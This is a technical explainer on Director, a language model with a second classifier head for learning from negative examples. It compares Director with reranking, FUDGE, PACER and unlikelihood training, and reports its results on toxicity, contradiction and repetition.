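# Director: a language model with a second output head trained on negative examples

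## Learning from bad examples before Director

Director is a design for language models that learn from text labelled bad as well as from text worth imitating. Arora, Shuster and colleagues at Meta AI and McGill University introduced it in *Director* (2022), mainly to make chatbots less toxic, repetitive and self-contradictory. It adds a second output layer, a classifier, to an ordinary language model, and the model uses both layers to choose each word.

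### Why the usual training can only imitate

Given a piece of text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words or fragments of words, but for most purposes they can be thought of as words. To write, the model uses these probabilities to pick a word, appends it, and repeats. It may pick the most likely word each time or draw one at random according to the probabilities. It may also keep several promising partial texts and extend each of them, a procedure called beam search.

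Training adjusts the model so that real text becomes probable. For a text of T words, x_1 to x_T, the loss is

L = −[log P(x_1) + log P(x_2 | x_1) + … + log P(x_T | x_1:T-1)]

where x_1:T-1 stands for all the words before the last one. If the model gave probability 0.5 to the word that in fact came next, that position adds about 0.69 to the loss. If it gave 0.01, the position adds about 4.6. Lowering the loss therefore means raising the probability of whatever word the writer used, and since the probabilities must sum to one, the other words give way.

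Suppose a moderator marks a reply as toxic. The reply is then a negative example, meaning a text labelled as something the model should not produce. The formula has no term for this label. If the developers put the reply into the training data, the model learns to write it. If they leave it out, the model learns nothing from it, because nothing distinguishes it from the countless harmless sentences that are also missing. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe a similar problem with repetition in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*. The standard loss treats a wrongly repeated word like every other word that did not come next, so the model may not learn to suppress it strongly enough.

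### Choosing among finished replies

The simplest remedy is to leave the language model unchanged and train a separate classifier, which can learn from both good and bad examples. In reranking, the language model writes several complete replies, the classifier scores them, and the system sends the best one. Google's chatbot model, described in *LaMDA* (2022), worked similarly. It generated candidate replies, filtered out those that a classifier flagged as unsafe, and ranked the rest for quality. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) describes a cruder method, in which a safety classifier checks the chatbot's only reply. If the reply fails, the system replaces it with a canned sentence or a change of subject.

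Reranking can only choose among the candidates the language model generates. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) encountered this limit in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, when they used reranking to avoid contradictions in dialogue. They asked crowdworkers to continue existing dialogues so that the last line contradicted an earlier one, and collected 17,713 such dialogues. Their best classifier pairs a new line with each earlier line by the same speaker and takes the highest contradiction score. They used it to rerank candidates from BlenderBot, Meta's open-domain chatbot. Beam search produced ten candidates, but many were slight rephrasings of one another, so when the classifier flagged the top candidate as a contradiction, it often flagged the others too.

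If each of ten candidates has an even chance of being bad and the ten are independent, all ten are bad about once in a thousand times. If they are near-copies, they tend to be all good or all bad, so the chance that none is usable stays close to one in two. More varied sampling helps but risks odder replies. Generating more candidates also helps, but it takes more time, and a model that goes wrong at the third word still writes the whole reply before the classifier checks it.

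### FUDGE: a forecast for every candidate word

Guided decoding intervenes earlier. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), uses the term for any method that adjusts the model's next-word probabilities with a guidance function. Two early examples are GeDi, which reweights words with a second language model, and PPLM, which uses gradients from a small classifier to shift the generator's internal activations. The most relevant to Director is *FUDGE* (Future Discriminators for Generation), by Yang and Klein (2021).

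Their method follows from Bayes' rule. Write y for the property the text should have, such as being acceptable. The aim is to draw the next word x_t from P(x_t | x_1:t-1, y), the probability of the word given both the text so far and the property. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(x_t | x_1:t-1, y) = P(x_t, y | x_1:t-1) / P(y | x_1:t-1)

The top of the fraction, the chance of getting this word and an acceptable text, splits into P(x_t | x_1:t-1) × P(y | x_1:t). The bottom does not depend on x_t. It is the same number for every candidate word, so it only rescales the result, which leaves

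P(x_t | x_1:t-1, y) ∝ P(x_t | x_1:t-1) P(y | x_1:t)

A language model already computes the first factor. A classifier computes the second from the text up to and including the candidate word.

In an invented example, a language model gives the next word after "I think you are" a probability of 0.5 for "stupid", 0.3 for "wrong" and 0.2 for "kind". A classifier estimates the chance of an acceptable reply with each word as 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Multiplying each word's two numbers gives 0.05, 0.24 and 0.18, and dividing these by their total, 0.47, gives new probabilities of about 0.11, 0.51 and 0.38. "Wrong" is now the most likely word, though the language model has not changed.

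FUDGE's classifier learns to predict, from an unfinished text, whether the finished one will have a given property. To train it, Yang and Klein cut each labelled text off after every word and give each of these beginnings the label of the complete text. In one of their examples, where the topic was space, the system wrote of "a mysterious ship" even though "ship" was not on the list of target words. The phrase led easily to "Earth", which was. When toxic text is labelled this way, the same harmless opening words get one label if they begin an insult and the opposite label if they begin a compliment, so the classifier can predict little until later words show which it is.

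FUDGE needs only the generator's output probabilities, so a developer can swap in a larger generator as long as it divides text into the same tokens. A developer can also combine several classifiers by adding their log-probabilities, which assumes that the properties they detect are independent given the text. Yang and Klein could easily have strengthened the classifier's influence by multiplying its output by a constant, but they chose not to because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule.

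The second factor takes a lot of computation because the candidate x_t is part of the classifier's input, x_1:t, so the classifier must run again for each candidate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a reply of 20 words would need a million classifier evaluations. A classifier that reads from left to right can reuse its computation on the text so far, but it still has to process each candidate separately. Yang and Klein use a classifier much smaller than the generator and score only the 200 most likely words at each step, so the same reply needs 4,000 evaluations. *SyRuP* (2026), a method for making models follow the standing instructions in their system prompts, also scores only words that are already plausible under the base model.

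Both shortcuts have drawbacks. A word outside the top 200 cannot appear, however acceptable it is, and Yang and Klein say the method cannot guarantee the desired property in every output. A small classifier may be enough to judge metre or topic. Judging whether a reply contradicts something said six turns ago is harder and would call for a larger classifier, which would have to run thousands of times per reply and sit in memory beside the generator.

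### PACER: scoring only some of the words

Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021), in *Am I Me or You?*, wanted this kind of guidance with less computation. They were working with LIGHT, a text-based fantasy game in which people and models play characters, and their models kept confusing their own character with others. In one exchange, a model playing a guest met a thief and then claimed to be a thief too. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the speaking character from a partial line and used it in a procedure they named PACER (Partial And Complete Efficient Re-ranking).

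PACER works during beam search. At a small share of word positions, say 5%, it takes the few most likely next words, say ten, and rescores each by the classifier's probability that the line stays in character with that word added. The language model proceeds as usual at the other positions, and the classifier ranks all the replies again once they are complete. For a 20-word reply, these settings require about ten classifier evaluations per partial reply in the beam during generation, compared with 4,000 for FUDGE, which rescores 200 candidates at every position. Raising the share of positions or the number of candidates gives more control but requires more computation.

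PACER therefore doesn't check most words. If the damaging word falls between two scored positions, only the final ranking can filter it out, and as with any reranking, this works only if another candidate is better. PACER makes a better candidate more likely, since even occasional rescoring should bring more suitable candidates into the final set. Like FUDGE, it still needs a second model at generation time.

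### Unlikelihood training: a penalty in the loss

A different line of work changes the language model itself. The obvious move would be to reverse the sign of the usual loss on bad text, but log p falls without limit as p approaches zero, so training could go on collecting reward for ever by making an already improbable word more improbable. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, used a better-behaved term. For a word the model should avoid, they add to the loss

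−log(1 − p(bad word))

which shrinks to zero as the word's probability does. A bad word with probability 0.01 costs about 0.01, one with probability 0.5 costs 0.69, and one with probability 0.99 costs 4.6. The ordinary loss stays in place for the correct next word, and a weight, α, sets how much the penalty counts.

The method aims to reduce repetition and comes in two forms. In the token-level form, the model trains on human text as usual, but at every position it is also penalized for giving probability to any word that has already appeared, except the true next word. If the text is "the cat sat on the mat", then at the last position the model learns to raise the probability of "mat" and lower that of "the", "cat", "sat" and "on". This needs no labels and little extra work. Its weakness is that the model trains only on continuing text that people wrote. A model stuck in a loop is continuing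 its own text, and human writing seldom repeats itself in that way.

The sequence-level form deals with that mismatch by training the model on text it writes itself. The model receives the beginning of a real text and writes a continuation, and the training program penalizes the words in it that belong to a repeated phrase. The model has to generate this continuation one word at a time, whereas ordinary training handles all positions of a text in parallel. Welleck and colleagues therefore used this form only in a final stage of fewer than 1,500 updates, mixed equally with updates on the loss the model had trained on before.

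A program can detect repetition, but someone has to label contradictions. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to such labelled data. The model was trained on coherent replies with the usual loss and on contradictory ones with the unlikelihood penalty, applied to every word. If a speaker has said that she has no pets, the word that makes "I walk my dog every morning" a contradiction is "dog", yet the penalty also falls on "I", "walk" and "every". Shuster and colleagues tried to be more selective in their LIGHT experiments by running their classifier over each partial reply and penalising only words at which it detected the wrong character. This again requires a second model, although only during training.

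The mathematics also causes a problem, because the probability taken from a bad word has to go to other words. Welleck and colleagues' own analysis shows that with one bad word and α set to 1, the update raises every other word in the vocabulary as soon as the bad word's probability exceeds one half. Jiang and colleagues object that this promotes words with no relevance to the sentence. They add that when several words are bad at once, no particular one is sure to fall, because the penalties on the others also affect it. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), a method for training models away from flawed reasoning, still avoids the plain unlikelihood loss because it would punish ordinary grammatical words and because it explodes on near-certain items such as punctuation, where p is close to 1.

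Jiang and colleagues' alternative compares each bad word directly with the right word for the same position and leaves irrelevant words alone. This works well for repetition, because the human text supplies the right word. It does not work for a reply that someone has only labelled toxic. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Cringe Loss* that such data shows what the model should not have written but not what it should have written instead.

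### The gap

Jason Weston, one of Director's four authors, had also co-written the work on unlikelihood, on reranking for contradictions and on PACER, so he knew the shortcomings of each. Arora and colleagues wanted to learn from negative examples and compute the product in FUDGE's formula at every word, without storing a second model or running a separate classifier on each candidate. Bayes' rule allows this because the two probabilities it uses can come from two networks or, as in Director, from two output layers on one network.

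## How Director's two heads are trained and combined

Director has a shared core of ordinary transformer layers with two output layers, or heads, on top. Suppose a chatbot has written "I like sports, but dislike" and must choose the next word. The core turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h, which both heads take as input. In the models that Arora and colleagues trained, h has 1,024 numbers, and this count is called the model's width.

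The language-model head stores 1,024 weights for every word in the vocabulary. It multiplies a word's weights by the matching numbers in h and adds up the products, which gives the word a raw score. A function called the softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities:

P_LM(v) = exp(u_v · h) / (sum of exp(u_w · h) over all words w)

Here u_v stands for the weights of word v. In an illustration by Arora and colleagues, this head gives "sports" a probability of 0.25, "you" 0.22 and "the" 0.2.

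The classifier head has its own 1,024 weights for every word, w_v, and computes raw scores in the same way. It then puts each one separately through a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

P_class(v) = σ(w_v · h)

The result estimates how likely the text is to be acceptable if v comes next. Unlike the language-model head's probabilities, these scores don't have to sum to one, so any number of words can be acceptable at once. In the illustration, "the" scores 0.99. "Sports" scores 0.05 because it would contradict the first half of the sentence, and "you" scores 0.05 because it would be rude.

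### Two losses and two kinds of label

The language-model head learns from ordinary text with the usual loss, L_LM. The classifier head learns from labelled text with

L_class = −log P(y_t = c | x_1:t)

where y_t is the predicted label for word x_t and c is the correct one. For an acceptable word the loss is −log P_class(x_t), and for a bad word it is −log(1 − P_class(x_t)).

The formula for bad words is the same as the unlikelihood penalty, but it lowers a sigmoid score, which can fall without any other score rising.

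The complete training loss is

L_train = L_LM + γ L_class

where γ, the mixing weight, sets how much the classifier counts. In practice, Arora and colleagues drew each batch from either the ordinary or the labelled text and applied only the matching loss. The language-model head therefore never learns to imitate the toxic examples. Both losses do change the shared core, which has to serve two purposes at once. The researchers began with a trained language model and stopped when the average of the two losses on held-out text no longer improved. They also tried freezing the core and the language-model head and training only the classifier head. This leaves the original language model intact, but it produced a weaker classifier.

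For toxicity, people had judged whole comments or replies, so Arora and colleagues copied each text's label to every word in it. In "You are a moron", all four words are labelled bad, though only the last is an insult. The head can still learn to single out the insult. Suppose 100 labelled texts begin "You are a" and 40 of them are toxic. The score for "a" that minimizes the loss is then 0.6, the share of acceptable texts. If nearly all the texts that continue with "moron" are toxic, the best score for "moron" is close to zero. The head thus learns to forecast whether the whole text will be acceptable, as FUDGE's classifier does. When the researchers ran a toxic reply from the original chatbot through the trained head, the offensive words ranked in the lowest-scoring tenth. They copied labels in the same way for contradictions.

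For repetition, a program can label each word separately. Arora and colleagues had GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI language model, write continuations and marked the words that belonged to a repeated phrase of a given length, such as three words. If the model wrote "I was very happy to hear that. I was very happy to see him", the second "I was very happy to" would count as bad and "see him" as good. Their best version covered repeated phrases of up to four words and gave longer ones more weight. They could generate all this text before training, whereas sequence-level unlikelihood training has to generate it during training.

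### Choosing a word

To write, Director multiplies the two heads' outputs for each word, with the classifier's score raised to the power γ:

P(x_t) = P_LM(x_t) × P_class(x_t)^γ / Z

Z is the sum of these products over the whole vocabulary, so that the new probabilities add up to one. In an invented example, only three words can follow "I like sports, but dislike":

| Next word | Language-model head | Classifier head | Result at γ = 1 | Result at γ = 5 |
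|---|---|---|---|---|
| sports | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.00003 |
| cooking | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| mornings | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

At γ = 1, the products are 0.06, 0.27 and 0.08, and dividing each by their sum, 0.41, gives the final probabilities. At γ = 5, the classifier scores become 0.00001, 0.59 and 0.33 before the multiplication, which nearly rules out "sports". At γ = 0, the classifier has no effect.

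Bayes' rule gives γ = 1, and any other value comes from tuning. Even γ = 1 follows the rule only approximately, because the rule requires both probabilities to describe the same body of text, but in the toxicity experiments the language-model head was trained on Reddit and the classifier head on Wikipedia comments and labelled chatbot dialogues.

Training and generation can use different values of γ. For their best safety model, Arora and colleagues used 5 at generation, but their appendix gives the training value as 0.2 in one place and 0.1 in another. For contradictions they used 0.5 in training and 1 at generation, and for repetition 0.1 and 0.8. In the safety experiments, low values in training and high values at generation produced the safest models, but the quality of the replies fell steadily as the generation value rose. One possible reason, which the table illustrates, is that a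 high power also magnifies small differences in score that may mean nothing. "Cooking" and "mornings" are both acceptable, and the language model makes "cooking" three times as likely as "mornings", but at γ = 5 it becomes more than five times as likely.

How high γ needs to be depends on how strongly the language model prefers the bad word. Laabid and Garg (2026), in *Margin-calibrated Classifier Guidance for Property-driven Synthesis Planning*, work out the condition for the same decoding rule in models that propose chemical reactions. For an acceptable word a to overtake the language model's favourite f,

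P_class(a) / P_class(f) > (P_LM(f) / P_LM(a))^(1/γ)

In the example, "sports" is twice as likely as "cooking", so at γ = 1 "cooking" needs more than twice the classifier score to rank above it. If "sports" were a hundred times as likely, "cooking" would need more than a hundred times the score at γ = 1, but only about 2.5 times at γ = 5. A high γ can therefore make up for a classifier that separates words only weakly.

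Laabid and Garg argue that the standard classification loss, which Director also uses, leaves the separation too weak on their data because the decisive combinations of text and next token are rare. They add a loss that enforces a minimum separation. Toxic comments may not be sparse in the same way, but stronger guidance seems to involve a similar trade-off in both settings. Raising the guidance strength in their experiments increased the share of reactions of the requested type by 7.7 percentage points but lowered the share that passed a chemical plausibility check by 6.4 points.

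Only differences between the candidate words' scores affect the reply. If every word scores 0.2, the scores cancel out and leave the language model's probabilities unchanged. The chatbot has an encoder, which reads the conversation, and a decoder, which writes the reply. In the toxicity training, most of the labelled texts were single comments with no conversation before them, so Arora and colleagues gave the encoder a copy of the comment. The classifier head could in principle infer the label from this copy before the first word of the reply. If it relied on the copy alone, it would give every word the same low score after a toxic message, and the scores would have no effect on the reply. The researchers also tried leaving the encoder's input empty and training only on longer dialogues, but the copies worked best on their validation data.

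### Scoring the whole vocabulary in one pass

Director's core takes only the text so far as input, whereas FUDGE's classifier also takes the candidate word. In Director, the weights w_v in the classifier head represent each candidate word v. The core therefore runs only once per position, which the language model requires anyway, and one matrix multiplication then scores the whole vocabulary.

The classifier head is as large as the language-model head. In GPT-2 Medium, with a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of 50,257, it adds about 51 million weights to a model of roughly 350 million. The separate classifier that Arora and colleagues used for FUDGE and PACER has 300 million weights. The head adds a smaller share of weights in bigger models, because the weights in a transformer layer grow with the square of the width, while the head's weights grow only in proportion to it.

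A separate classifier can also add little computation if it is small enough. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) used GPT-2 Small to score each of the most likely next words. The classifier reads the text with that word added and predicts a reward ρ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the word's probability by e^(βρ), where β sets the strength of the adjustment, much as γ does in Director. Generation took 3.4 times as much computation with GPT-2 Large as the generator, but only about 3% more with LLaMA 65B, a much larger model from Meta.

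Deng and Raffel's small classifier, like FUDGE's, can serve several generators, whereas Director's head works only with the core it was trained on. But Director's head can use everything that core computes, however large the core is. Deng and Raffel also treat copied labels differently. Their training loss gives the first word a weight of one, the second two, and so on, so the label counts for little until there is enough text to justify it.

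Other methods also score many words at once. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) presents a version of reward-augmented decoding that scores every word in one pass of the reward model. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) runs a reward model once per word alongside a generator that takes images as well as text. *SyRuP* computes one vector at each step and uses it to score all the plausible next words.

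### Words without a label

The classifier head scores every word in the vocabulary in one pass, but a labelled text provides a target only for the word that came next. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the other 50,256 sigmoid outputs at each position have no target. Their scores still enter the decoding rule, which may therefore arbitrarily raise or lower the probability of words that are rare in the labelled data.

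Arora and colleagues propose a remedy that they call explicit label normalization. At each position, an extra loss pushes the scores of all the other words towards 0.5:

L_norm = δ × (average of (P_class(v) − 0.5)² over all words v except x_t)

The weight δ was 0.5 for toxicity and 1 for the other two tasks. If all the unlabelled words score 0.5, the classifier does not change their relative probabilities. The probability of a word that scores 0.1 falls relative to theirs by a factor of five at γ = 1, and by a factor of 3,125 at γ = 5. The extra loss improved results in most of the experiments.

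A fixed neutral value could give words missing from the labelled data an unfair advantage when the text so far is already bad. After an insult, almost every continuation in the data carries the bad label, so even harmless words may score about 0.1. A word that never appeared there, and that training has pushed to 0.5, would then score five times as high. Troshin and colleagues instead let the neutral value depend on the text so far. Their model predicts one score for that text and a separate adjustment for each possible next word, and an extra loss pushes the adjustments of randomly chosen words towards zero. A word about which the model has learned nothing then gets the same score as the text before it. In their tests, this made the guided text somewhat more fluent, with about the same reduction in toxicity.

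### What a one-pass head cannot express

A classifier that reads each candidate word as part of the text can relate it to the earlier words in every layer, but Director uses the candidate only in the last step, the product w_v · h. Troshin and colleagues analysed how this limits their own one-pass model. The model's raw scores can be arranged in a table with a row for every possible text so far and a column for every word. The table's rank, the number of independent patterns it contains, cannot exceed the model's width, however many texts and words there are. If the width is 1,024, for example, every row is a mixture of the same 1,024 patterns.

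Some rules need a higher rank. In an example by Troshin and colleagues, each first name on a list of full names may precede its own surname but none of the surnames above it, and the other combinations are unknown. In a table with first names as rows and surnames as columns, the rule has ones on the diagonal, zeros below it and unknown values above. The determinant is 1 whatever the unknown values are, so the rank equals the number of names. They tested a list of 1,024 names on models built from GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768. The model that processed each candidate separately fitted the rule with a mean squared error below 0.000005, while the error of the one-pass model stayed above 0.0001.

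*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* includes a proof that its one-pass reward model can steer a generator to any distribution that a conventional reward model could produce. Troshin and colleagues object that a similar result for another method assumes a network that can produce any set of scores, while real models have a limited width.

Troshin and colleagues did not test Director, so applying their argument to it is an inference. The sigmoid makes that inference less direct, because the rank limit applies to the raw scores, while Director's decoding rule uses the scores after the sigmoid. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) proves that an output function containing a sigmoid can avoid a similar limit on language models. That function multiplies exp(z) by σ(z) and normalizes the result, which is what Director would compute at γ = 1 if its two heads had identical weights.

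*Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (Grivas, Vergari and Lopez, 2023) is more directly relevant because it studies classifiers with one sigmoid per label, the same form as Director's head. With a width of two and three labels, such a layer can produce only six of the eight combinations of yes and no, and the share shrinks rapidly as the number of labels grows beyond the width. The paper also proves that a width of 2k + 1 is enough for every combination with at most k labels switched on, if the weights have a particular form. If the unknown pairs in the name example count as forbidden, each first name allows just one surname, so k is 1 and a width of three would be enough to separate allowed from forbidden surnames.

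By the same theorem, a head of width 1,024 could forbid any set of up to 511 words. Director's limit is therefore probably looser than the rank argument suggests, at least for rules that forbid only a few words at a time. But ordinary training may not find suitable weights. Grivas and colleagues examined a medical classifier of width 50 with 8,921 labels and found label combinations in the test data that it could never produce.

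Toxicity and sentiment do not seem to need a high rank. Troshin and colleagues showed that tables of rank 768 could reproduce the labels in both of their training sets almost exactly, with mean squared errors below 0.000001. This is partly because most beginnings of texts occur only once, so their rows contain a single known score and are easy to fit. But the model that scored candidates separately, which could have used a higher rank, also learned a table whose rank was below its width.

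The one-pass model also came close to the slower classifier when guiding GPT-2 Large. Troshin and colleagues generated 25 continuations of each prompt and averaged the highest toxicity score in each set. At one guidance strength, the average was 0.149 when the classifier scored 20 candidates separately and 0.143 when a one-pass model trained directly on the labels scored them. The one-pass model's text was less fluent, with a perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is under a larger language model) of 14.8 against 12.6. Training it to imitate the slower classifier lowered perplexity to 12.7 but raised toxicity to 0.160. A version with a sigmoid and a classification loss, which is closer to Director, did slightly worse than their standard one.

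None of these tests involved contradictions, which are more like the name example. Whether "dog" is acceptable in "I walk my dog" can depend on a remark about pets several turns earlier. With a one-pass head, h has to capture that dependence before the head scores "dog".

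## What the experiments found on toxicity, contradiction and repetition

Arora and colleagues trained separate Director models against toxicity, contradiction and repetition, and left a single model for all three to future work. Director clearly outperformed the competing methods on toxicity. It did slightly better than PACER on contradiction, and worse than one form of unlikelihood training on repetition.

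### Toxic replies to toxic comments

The safety test used a BlenderBot model with 400 million weights, trained on Reddit conversations. When someone insults this chatbot, it tends to insult them back, often in the same words. The researchers gave it toxic Wikipedia comments as prompts and measured classifier accuracy, the share of replies that a separate classifier judged safe. To check that ordinary conversation did not suffer, they also measured generation F1, the word overlap with human replies, on friendly conversations from the ConvAI2 dataset.

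The reranker, FUDGE and PACER used the same chatbot, and their separate classifiers were trained on the same labelled text as Director's classifier head. The table gives test results for safety and for the contradiction experiment described below.

| Method | Safety: accuracy | Safety: seconds per example | Contradiction: accuracy | Contradiction: seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.607 | 0.228 | 0.770 | 0.195 |
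| FUDGE | 0.628 | 1.988 | 0.880 | 7.347 |
| PACER | 0.731 | 3.726 | 0.915 | 7.561 |
| Reranker | 0.746 | 0.247 | 0.870 | 0.203 |
| Director, frozen core | 0.775 | 0.523 | 0.914 | 0.238 |
| Director | 0.903 | 0.316 | 0.921 | 0.190 |
| Director, label normalization | 0.933 | 0.286 | 0.942 | 0.238 |

Director reduced the share of unsafe replies from 39% to 10%, or to 7% with explicit label normalization. The reranker, the best of the rival methods, gave unsafe replies to a quarter of the prompts. Generation F1 hardly varied, from 0.153 for the reranker to 0.159 for the baseline. The researchers found a similar pattern with a three-billion-parameter BlenderBot model. This larger baseline was slightly less safe, with 43.9% of its replies unsafe. Director reduced that share to 13.8%, compared with 28.6% for PACER and 33.4% for the reranker.

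FUDGE's poor result may be partly due to its settings. Arora and colleagues let it rescore only the ten most likely words at each position, whereas Yang and Klein had used 200. Arora and colleagues also describe FUDGE as multiplying the two probabilities directly, while the best safety version of Director raised its classifier score to the fifth power. In the contradiction test, where Director used a power of one, FUDGE came within about four points of it. Some of Director's lead on safety may therefore come from stronger guidance, which a separate classifier could also apply. Arora and colleagues tried different mixing weights for several methods, but they do not specify which.

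Director took 39% longer per example than the baseline on safety and slightly less time on contradiction. These timings are rough. The frozen version took 0.523 seconds per example on safety and ordinary Director took 0.316, even though freezing the core during training does not change the amount of computation per word afterwards. Differences in reply length could also affect time per example. FUDGE and PACER took about 9 to 39 times as long as the baseline. PACER was slower than FUDGE in both tests, although it was designed to save computation. The reranker was faster than Director on safety, so Director's advantages over it are better replies and not needing a second model in memory.

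### Contradictions

For the second test, the researchers fine-tuned BlenderBot on Blended Skill Talk, a group of dialogue datasets that includes ConvAI2. They took the labelled examples from DECODE, Nie and colleagues' collection of human-written contradictions, and used a classifier trained on the same collection to evaluate the replies.

Director's accuracy of 0.921 was only 0.6 points above PACER's 0.915, and PACER had the higher F1, 0.177 against 0.171, so the two were similar in quality. But PACER took about 40 times as long per example. Label normalization raised Director's accuracy to 0.942, with an F1 of 0.173.

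Director's lead was larger on the validation data, at around 97% against 90% for PACER. Arora and colleagues used those data to choose the best configuration of each method, which tends to favour configurations that scored well partly by luck. PACER's score held up on the test set, while Director's fell by about five points, or three with label normalization. When Adolphs and colleagues later retrained Director and used the same evaluation classifier, it scored 94.7%. A lead of about three points over PACER therefore seems achievable.

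### Repetition

Director needs labelled text, which the paper lists as a limitation because ordinary language models can learn from any text. The limitation doesn't apply to repetition, because a program can supply the labels.

The base model was GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned to write the next sentence of a document. It always chose the most likely word, which makes loops common. Arora and colleagues counted repeated sequences of one to five words, including those copied from the prompt, and combined the counts into a score:

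Repeat score = R_1 × log₂[(2R_1 + 4R_2 + 8R_3 + 16R_4 + 32R_5) / (R_1 + R_2 + R_3 + R_4 + R_5)]

R_1 is the number of repeated words, R_2 the number of repeated two-word sequences, and so on. If ten single words recur in a text but no sequence of two or more words does, the fraction equals 2, its logarithm is 1, and the score is 10. If the ten words form one repeated phrase, they also contain nine two-word sequences, eight three-word sequences, seven four-word sequences and six five-word sequences, and the score is about 34. The researchers interpret the score as the equivalent number of repeated words, but this cannot be literally true, because the baseline scored 74.75 on texts that averaged 51 words.

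| Method | Repeat score (lower is better) | Repeated three-word sequences | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 74.75 | 14.96 | 50.8 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 32.08 | 4.06 | 37.2 |
| Director, four-word phrases | 22.92 | 2.05 | 30.4 |
| GPT-2 with phrase blocking | 20.99 | 0.19 | 44.2 |
| Director, phrases of up to four words | 20.50 | 1.48 | 30.3 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 16.30 | 1.09 | 29.7 |
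| Director, fixed length | 35.95 | 2.13 | 52.0 |

Director's best version did better than token-level unlikelihood but worse than sequence-level unlikelihood. The sequence-level form also had a slightly higher F1 (0.119 against 0.115), but it takes more compute to train. Label normalization did not help here, changing the four-word version's score from 22.92 to 23.34.

Phrase blocking, which forbids the model to produce the same three-word phrase twice, needs no training and did about as well as Director. Arora and colleagues object that a blocked model often repeats itself in slightly different words. In one of their examples, the prompt is a headline about a Canadian woman who survived three days in a car stuck on a mud road in Iowa. GPT-2 copied the headline over and over, and the blocked version began by paraphrasing it. Director wrote a new sentence saying the woman had been trapped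 on a Canadian highway and had died. This sentence gets a better repeat score because it is new, but none of the test's measures depends on whether it is true.

Director's texts were also much shorter than the baseline's, which lowers the repetition score because a short text has fewer opportunities to repeat anything. To test this, the researchers made a version of Director write 52 words every time. It appears to be the four-word version, whose score rose from 22.92 to 35.95. The score rose 57% while the text became 71% longer, so the extra length is enough to explain the increase. At nearly the same length as the baseline, Director still had less than half the baseline's score. Most of the remaining repetition was of single words, which recur in any text of this length. Director had 21.95 of these repeats per text, against the baseline's 25.78. Repeated five-word sequences fell from 12.59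 to 0.45. In another test, using GPT-2 Large and a fixed length of 60 tokens, repeated three-word sequences fell from 12.1 to 1.4 while F1 stayed at 0.104.

Length therefore does not explain Director's improvement over the baseline. It matters more in the comparison with phrase blocking, where dividing each score by the average length gives a rough rate of 0.68 for Director's best version and 0.48 for blocking. Sequence-level unlikelihood produced texts about as short as Director's, so its lower score reflects less repetition.

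### The cost of sharing a core

With the core frozen, accuracy on safety fell from 0.903 to 0.775, and the repeat score rose to 34.27. Accuracy on contradiction fell by less than a point. One layer on top of the original model's internal numbers was apparently enough to recognize contradictions about as well as the full version did, but not toxicity or repetition.

Director's advantage on toxicity depends heavily on retraining the core as well as adding a second head. With the core frozen, Director still scored slightly above the reranker and didn't require storing a separate classifier. A developer who needs to keep a chatbot's language model unchanged could still get some benefit from it.

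Arora and colleagues report that in some experiments retraining made the language-model head slightly worse at predicting real text, presumably because the two heads share a core. They suggest that larger models might have room for both tasks. They tested a model with three billion weights but reported only classifier accuracy and F1, so that test does not show whether they are right. Another option is to give the classifier head a few layers of its own. Preliminary experiments suggested that this improves the classifier but uses more memory and slows generation somewhat.

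### Human ratings and the evaluation classifier

Human raters judged a much smaller share of replies safe than the evaluation classifier did. On 150 of the toxic prompts, they judged 107 of Director's replies (71%) and 54 of the baseline's (36%) safe. On the full test set, the classifier had passed at least 90% of Director's replies and 61% of the baseline's. With 150 replies, chance could move Director's figure by about seven points either way, which is too little to explain the gap between the raters and the classifier. Raters preferred Director's reply 67 times and the baseline's 17 times, with 66 ties.

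Director beat the baseline by 35 points according to the raters and about 30 according to the classifier, so the improvement is well supported. The claim that nine in ten of its replies are safe is not well supported, because the raters judged its replies to almost three in ten toxic comments unsafe. The raters did not rate any replies from the reranker, FUDGE or PACER, so only the classifier supports Director's lead over these methods.

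Arora and colleagues call the evaluation classifier independent, but according to their appendix, they also used it as the reranker. *Mix and Match* (2022), which describes another method of guiding text with classifiers, warns that a system will naturally score well on the classifier that guides it, and adds outside classifiers for a fairer comparison. The reranker has this advantage in the Director experiments because it sent the candidate that the evaluation classifier scored highest. It still failed on a quarter of prompts, where the classifier must have rejected every candidate.

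Director has a weaker connection to the evaluation classifier. Its classifier head was trained on the same safety datasets and may make the same errors. FUDGE's and PACER's classifiers were also trained on these datasets, so the overlap probably does not explain Director's lead over them. But it could exaggerate all three methods' improvement over the baseline, which had no such training.

Adolphs and colleagues used a different classifier, the Perspective API, a widely used service that scores online comments for toxicity. It classified 77.2% of the baseline's replies as safe, compared with 97.7% of their retrained Director's replies on validation prompts and 100% on test prompts. The improvement therefore does not depend on one classifier, although Perspective's figures are even further from the human ratings than the original figures were.

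Both classifiers may miss things that matter in conversation. Arora and colleagues report that the original one is about 94% accurate on human-labelled Wikipedia comments. A chatbot's replies are a different kind of text, and a reply can be offensive because it agrees with an insult, even if it contains no offensive word. In one example from Adolphs and colleagues, someone calls another person a pig, and Director answers that it is glad not to be the only one who thought so. Replies like this could account for part of the gap between the classifier and the raters.

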